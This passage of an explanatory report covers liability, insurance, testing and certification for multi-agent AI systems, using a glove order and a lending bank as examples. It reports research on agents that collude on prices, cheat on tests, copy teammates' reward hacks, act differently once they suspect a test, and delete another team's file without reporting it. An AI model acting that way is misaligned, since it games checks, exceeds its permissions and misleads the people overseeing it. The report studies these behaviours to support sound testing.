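The evidence on controls against collusion is mixed. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. Reid and colleagues suggest reading the agents' reasoning, but Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and concluded in *Faithful yet Collusive* that this is not enough on its own. A marketplace would also have to look for matching price rises among sellers.

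All these markets were simulated. The best evidence from a real market concerns older software. According to Reid and colleagues, profit margins at German petrol stations with one or two local competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

### A wrong order across three companies

Suppose a hospital's buying agent needs 200 boxes of surgical gloves at €6 each. It asks a marketplace's agent for "200 units". The marketplace's agent matches the request with a supplier that sells gloves in cartons of ten boxes, and the supplier's agent offers 200 units for €12,000. By then, the hospital's purchasing manager has lowered the buying agent's limit from €20,000 to €10,000. But the agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, a fault that Reid and colleagues describe in a similar example. It accepts the offer, and 2,000 boxes arrive.

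#### Who can reconstruct it

Each company's log accurately shows an order for 200 units. The mistake shows up only when someone compares what "unit" meant to the hospital with what it meant to the supplier. The marketplace is best placed to do this because it dealt with both, but it may not want to publish evidence against itself.

Reid and colleagues recommend that companies sign their own records and link them through a shared identity system and a log that nobody can secretly alter.

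Even with complete logs, investigators may not be able to tell which agent caused a failure. Nugteren cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in only 53.5% of cases. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of them. The error in the glove order is easier to trace because it involves a single word.

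No public authority is likely to investigate, because buying gloves is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. Even for high-risk systems, the Act splits incident reports between authorities. Developers of the most powerful models report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities.

The companies could easily have prevented the mistake by requiring both agents to restate the terms before committing, as Reid and colleagues suggest. The hospital's software could then have compared "2,000 boxes, €12,000" with its original request.

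#### Who had authority

In law, an *agent* is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. Software is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense or owe anyone money. Courts generally treat its actions as those of the company that uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision follows the general approach but doesn't bind other courts.

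Agency law is still useful as an analogy. *Actual authority* is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and *apparent authority* is what the principal has led others to believe the agent may do. The hospital had withdrawn its agent's actual authority to spend more than €10,000. If the hospital had previously presented the agent as able to spend €20,000 and told nobody about the change, a court would probably hold the hospital to the order. The result could be different if the agent's credential had shown the current limit, because the supplier could then have checked it.

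#### Who pays

A contract doesn't normally require a human decision. In the US, for example, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms.

The hospital could argue that the order was a mistake. Many legal systems don't let a seller take advantage of a mistake it knew about, but it is unclear what "knew" means when software makes the sale. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program could only do what the programmer had written. This test fits a language-model agent poorly, since nobody writes its steps in advance. The hospital would have a better argument if the supplier's staff had noticed the unusual quantity before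 shipping.

| Legal route | What it depends on | Likely result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the supplier | Whether the supplier knew, or should have known, about the mistake | It pays €12,000 unless it can prove this or negotiate a return |
| Contract with the marketplace | Whether the marketplace promised to match quantities correctly, and any cap on its liability | It may recover part of the loss |
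| Agency principles | What the hospital led others to believe about the limit | They probably bind it to the order |
| Product liability | Whether a defect injured a person or caused other damage that the law covers | It has no claim |

These results would vary between countries, but the hospital is likely to bear much of the loss. The law determines who is liable here, although a lawsuit could cost more than the €10,800 of unwanted gloves.

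### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The product liability row would change if the marketplace's agent had substituted latex gloves and a patient with a latex allergy had suffered a severe reaction. If a defect in the agent caused the injury, the patient could have a claim against its maker, as well as any claim against the hospital for poor care.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells one under its own brand counts as the manufacturer and is liable even if it was not at fault. It can't use a contract to avoid liability to the victim. An organisation that builds an agent for its own use, such as a bank or hospital, also counts as a manufacturer.

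The directive covers injury, psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim. It also has several rules that matter for linked agents:

- When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. A manufacturer therefore can't simply reply that its agent was safe on its own.
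- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal role once the victim shows that it is likely.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, while it controls the software. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that the €500 deductible for property damage disappears.

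The main gap is that the directive gives customers no claim for money lost when their agent pays a fraudster. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses themselves.

Some countries may also adopt the new rules late. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so victims there would have to rely on existing law until Austria passes a new one.

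### Why insurers are cautious

Insurance can determine whether a victim gets paid, though it doesn't decide who is liable. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude losses from AI. Standard clauses that let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover became available in January 2026. But some specialist insurers began to sell cover for losses from AI errors. A hospital therefore has to read its own policy. Even without an AI exclusion, ordinary liability insurance probably wouldn't pay for the gloves, because it covers harm to others and not a company's own bad purchase.

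Correlated failures are a good reason for insurers to be cautious. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. It expects to pay about €10 million a year. If the failures are independent, a year with more than 20 claims will happen less than once in 500 years. But if all the companies use the same model and any fault affects all of them at once, the expected total is still €10 million a year, with a 1% chance each year of €1 billion in claims. An insurer could limit this risk by capping how many of its customers rely on one model, if customers disclose which models their agents use.

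### Whether existing law is enough

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law that would make AI companies liable for harm in the same way as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which do not yet apply.

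Kokalari's reply doesn't deal with compensation, because the AI Act mainly imposes duties and fines. A stronger argument against a new law is that existing law already covers many losses. Contracts can allocate losses between companies that know each other, and the revised directive covers injuries to individuals. Legislators could wait to see how courts apply the directive.

That argument is weaker where no contract exists and no single company caused the harm. If pricing agents keep the cost of insurance high without an agreement, customers may have nobody to sue. In an open environment, the victim may not even know whose agent was involved. Supporters of new rules have three main proposals for such cases:

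- **Shared registries** would tie each agent to an accountable person or company. The technical standards exist, but Reid and colleagues point out that no widely trusted body issues such identities. A registry also can't force a stranger's agent to register, although marketplaces could refuse those that don't.
- **Mandatory insurance** would protect victims when the responsible company can't pay, much as motor insurance does. Insurers would struggle to set a fair price, however, because companies rarely publish their agents' failures. If few insurers offered cover, the requirement could in effect ban smaller companies from using agents.
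- **New duties** could require platforms to watch for collusion and pause trading when prices behave strangely. Platforms see patterns that no single seller can. But a mistaken pause would also harm innocent sellers, and Reid and colleagues note that the legal protection for an operator who halts a whole system is unclear.

The case for registries is the strongest, because both courts and insurers need to know whose agent caused a loss. A duty to monitor prices is also reasonable for large marketplaces, which already hold the data. Mandatory insurance seems premature until insurers have enough claims to estimate the risk. The hospital in the glove case needed a marketplace contract that defined "unit" and gave it a day to cancel, and none of these measures would have helped it.

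## Testing and certification before release

The hospital could have caught its mistake over "units" before placing a real order by running its buying agent through practice orders on a test copy of the marketplace. A single practice order might have been enough if it had included a product that comes in cartons. Tests only reveal faults in the situations they cover, so an organisation has to decide which cases to run, how many it needs and what a clean result would prove.

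### Four kinds of evidence

A supplier may say that its agent has "passed testing" without saying which of four properties the tests measured:

- **Capability** is whether the agent can succeed at all. One correct order for 200 boxes of gloves shows that the buying agent can place such an order.
- **Reliability** is whether it succeeds every time, including when the wording or the product changes slightly.
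- **Security** is whether it still works properly under attack, for example when a supplier hides an instruction in a product description.
- **Conformity** is whether the agent, or the organisation that runs it, meets a written standard.

Evidence that an agent has one property is weak evidence that it has the others. A reliable agent may still follow a hidden instruction, and an agent that meets a record-keeping standard may still buy the wrong supplies.

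### Reliability on easy tasks and real work

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference between capability and reliability with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and asked 18 models each question six times, without giving the models tools.

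The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, calculated from six runs of each question. If a model makes one mistake in those 24 answers, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs for the question it missed are all correct, so its score for that family falls from 100% to 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires consistency. The strict measure also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Part of that gap came from refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures. In a bank, a refusal would usually send the case to an employee.

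Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for an agent that reads photographed payslips. More reasoning did little to help with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary work. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions (one per family), so a bank shouldn't compare its agents with an employee who never makes mistakes.

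Short questions also can't show whether an agent can do a job. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. An October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

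Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that looked only at the index could have assumed that those two were ready for such work. A bank can learn little about lending from research tasks at one organisation, but it can copy the method by having its agents process old applications and grading the results as it would grade an employee's.

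### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a bank wants its lending group to make fewer than one serious error in 1,000 applications. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent test cases produce no serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, the bank solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small error rates, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* test cases without a serious error, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

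| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors this still allows, at 500 applications a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every two days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 20 days |

The first row shows the calculation behind the 3% limit for the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot. The bank needs the 3,000 test cases in the third row, and most of the work is establishing the correct decision for each one. If that takes an employee ten minutes per case, the total is 500 hours.

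Even a group that meets the target can easily fail this test. A group that makes one error in 2,000 applications has half the error rate the bank allows, but it would complete 3,000 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. For a group that makes one error in 10,000, the chance of passing is 74%. If the bank decides in advance to allow one error, it needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

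After developers fix a fault, the count of clean runs has to start again with fresh cases, because the earlier runs came from a different version of the system. Rerunning the case that failed shows only that the fix works on that case.

### When clean runs prove less than they seem to

The rule of three applies only if the bank releases the same system it tested, and a supplier can change that system without the bank doing anything. For example, before Kelly and colleagues ran their final evaluation, the supplier had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A bank might also change the settings itself, such as by lowering the reasoning effort to save money. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 92.4% at very high reasoning effort and 74.3% at low effort.

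The test cases must also resemble the real ones and be independent of each other. A bank that runs 30 payslips through its agents 100 times each has 3,000 results covering only 30 payslips. On the exam, roughly half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. If the bank tested only payslips its agents can read, repeating the tests would never reveal consistent failures like these on other payslips.

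The rule does not hold for attackers, because they choose their cases. In a public competition in November 2026, reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, people trying to break models' safeguards succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. At 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Security tests therefore need to include attackers who adapt.

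*Test awareness* is a model's ability to recognise or suspect that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently. In one of the incidents Anthropic reviewed in July, a research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real. That difference was harmless, but a lending agent might take more care with an applicant called "Test User 17" than with a real one. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all share the flaw.

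The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real applications through the tools and forms the agents will use after release. It can then compare the error rate in testing with the rate in audited live cases. A large difference would be a warning that the agents behave differently when they recognise a test, although unrepresentative test cases could also cause it. Reading the agents' written reasoning for signs that they suspect a test may also help, but that reasoning doesn't always include what influenced their behaviour.

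### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's infrastructure. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some models cheated more when told not to cheat.

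NIST calls one form of this *solution contamination*, in which an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. A bank could cause this by accident if it replays last year's applications while the customer database still holds the incomes employees recorded. The income agent can then copy those figures without reading a payslip. The bank should give the agents a copy of the database as it stood on the day of each application.

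Tests often underestimate how frequently AI agents cheat. AISI used a language model to review the full record of each test run, and it treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the language model can miss cases.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

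In the results published in early December, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test has only 25 scenarios, which is enough to separate the best models from the worst, but the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means very little. The rates also depend on how tempting the scenarios are, so a bank can't multiply them by its number of applications to estimate how often its agent will cheat. A high rate is still a good reason to choose another model, especially for an agent whose work nobody checks.

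### Why approving each agent does not approve the group

Suppose a bank tests five lending agents separately and each completes 3,000 cases without a failure. The upper bound on each agent's failure rate is one in 1,000, but every application passes through all five agents, so the bounds add up to one in 200 for the group. The separate tests also don't include handovers, so two agents that define "monthly income" differently would both pass if each applied its own definition consistently.

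An agent's behaviour can also change when it sees what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written only to pass the test, but agents could report the fault instead.

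Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models and the rule were the same in both cases.

Detecting cheating was not enough to stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

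Cheating could carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so starting each case with a fresh agent is an easy precaution.

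Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a bank. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in a study by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models cheat least may depend on the setting.

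Bad single-agent results therefore carry over to groups more reliably than good ones. A misread payslip is still wrong when the next agent receives it, so a bad result usually carries over unless something catches the error. A good result is much weaker evidence because the agent was tested alone. The bank can use single-agent tests to reject unsuitable models with little effort, but it should run its 3,000 cases through the complete group.

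Tests of the whole group should create situations that tests of individual agents leave out. Testers could put a wrong decision in the shared record, marked as accepted, and count how many agents copy it. They could also take control of one agent and use it to attack the others from inside the group, which is how researchers found faults in a clinical system that had passed all its own tests. Replacing one agent with a newer version would show whether the others still interpret its output correctly.

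### What an organisation can be assessed against

A certificate is evidence that a standard has been met, so its value depends on what the standard requires. Some standards cover how an organisation manages its AI, and others cover what the agents do.

| Standard or programme | What it examines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nothing yet; it supports the development of standards, protocols and security tests | Began in February 2026 |
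| NIST's control overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems | Security controls around the agents, rather than the quality of their decisions | Drafts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes | Published in 2023; organisations can obtain certificates |
| European harmonised standards | Both, in separate standards | The set is incomplete |
| AIUC-1 | Both, including tests of an agent's behaviour | In use as a private scheme |

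NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research, including work on agent identity. NIST also plans security evaluations that would let customers compare products. Banks can't yet obtain a certificate through the initiative.

The draft overlays are closer to something an auditor could use. An *overlay* selects controls from NIST's general security catalogue, such as access limits and logging, and adapts them to one kind of system. A separate overlay for groups of agents is useful because the controls must also cover messages between agents and delegated authority. But the controls don't ensure that agents make accurate judgments, so a bank's agents could misjudge applicants' incomes even with every control in place.

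ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities, check its own performance and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The certificate applies to the management system, so a bank can hold one even if no auditor has measured how often its agents are wrong. It is still useful as evidence that someone at the bank is responsible for measuring this.

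The European standards have the most legal weight. These standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing to support the AI Act, cover quality management and technical matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider that follows a standard gains the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Act also lets the provider of a credit-scoring system assess its own conformity, so a high-risk system may be lawful without any outside examination.

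AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. It combines a review of an organisation's controls with repeated technical tests, which makes it the most relevant of the five to what agents do. Insurance gives the company a reason to want accurate tests, because its business suffers if certified agents cause large losses. But it also wants to sell certificates, and no regulator has to accept them. A customer should ask which version the testers examined, whether they tested the whole group, how many cases they ran and how many failed.

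### Releasing in stages instead of approving once

One-time approval rarely suits agents because it works for products that stay the same, and agents usually change. A *staged release* gives agents little authority at first and adds more as evidence from real work accumulates. The lending bank could start by having the agents process live applications while employees still make every decision. These cases are representative by definition, and no applicant depends on the agents' answers. At 500 applications a day, the bank could compare the agents' answers with employees' decisions on 3,000 applications in six days.

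The agents could then decide on small loans while employees check a sample of the decisions. Evidence would now arrive much more slowly: if employees fully check 20 applications a day, they need 150 days to check 3,000. The bank should base each expansion on the number of checked cases and the errors found in them, because months of unchecked work without a complaint prove little. It also has to define in advance which results would return the agents to an earlier stage.

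Staged release also has weaknesses. Some real applicants suffer from errors that earlier tests could have found. Bad loans may take a year to show up as missed payments, by which time the bank could have expanded the agents' authority several times. Attackers may also wait for a higher lending limit, because a group that can lend only €500 is hardly worth the effort, so a first stage without attacks is poor evidence that the group will be secure when it can lend €5,000.

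Before the first live decision, the bank should test security and confirm that the limits outside the model hold, because waiting for a real attack would be reckless. It can then establish reliability in stages, as long as it can reverse the errors. Before allowing actions that nobody can reverse, it needs the full number of error-free cases. In the EU, a staged release can't replace the conformity assessment that a high-risk system will need before it enters service.

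When the agents are given a new model, the group should go back to the first stage, but the bank can make the repeated testing shorter. It can replay the 3,000 saved cases overnight, since it already knows the right answers, and have employees examine only the decisions that changed. It should add some recent applications each time, because developers who see the same cases repeatedly will eventually adjust the agents to fit them.
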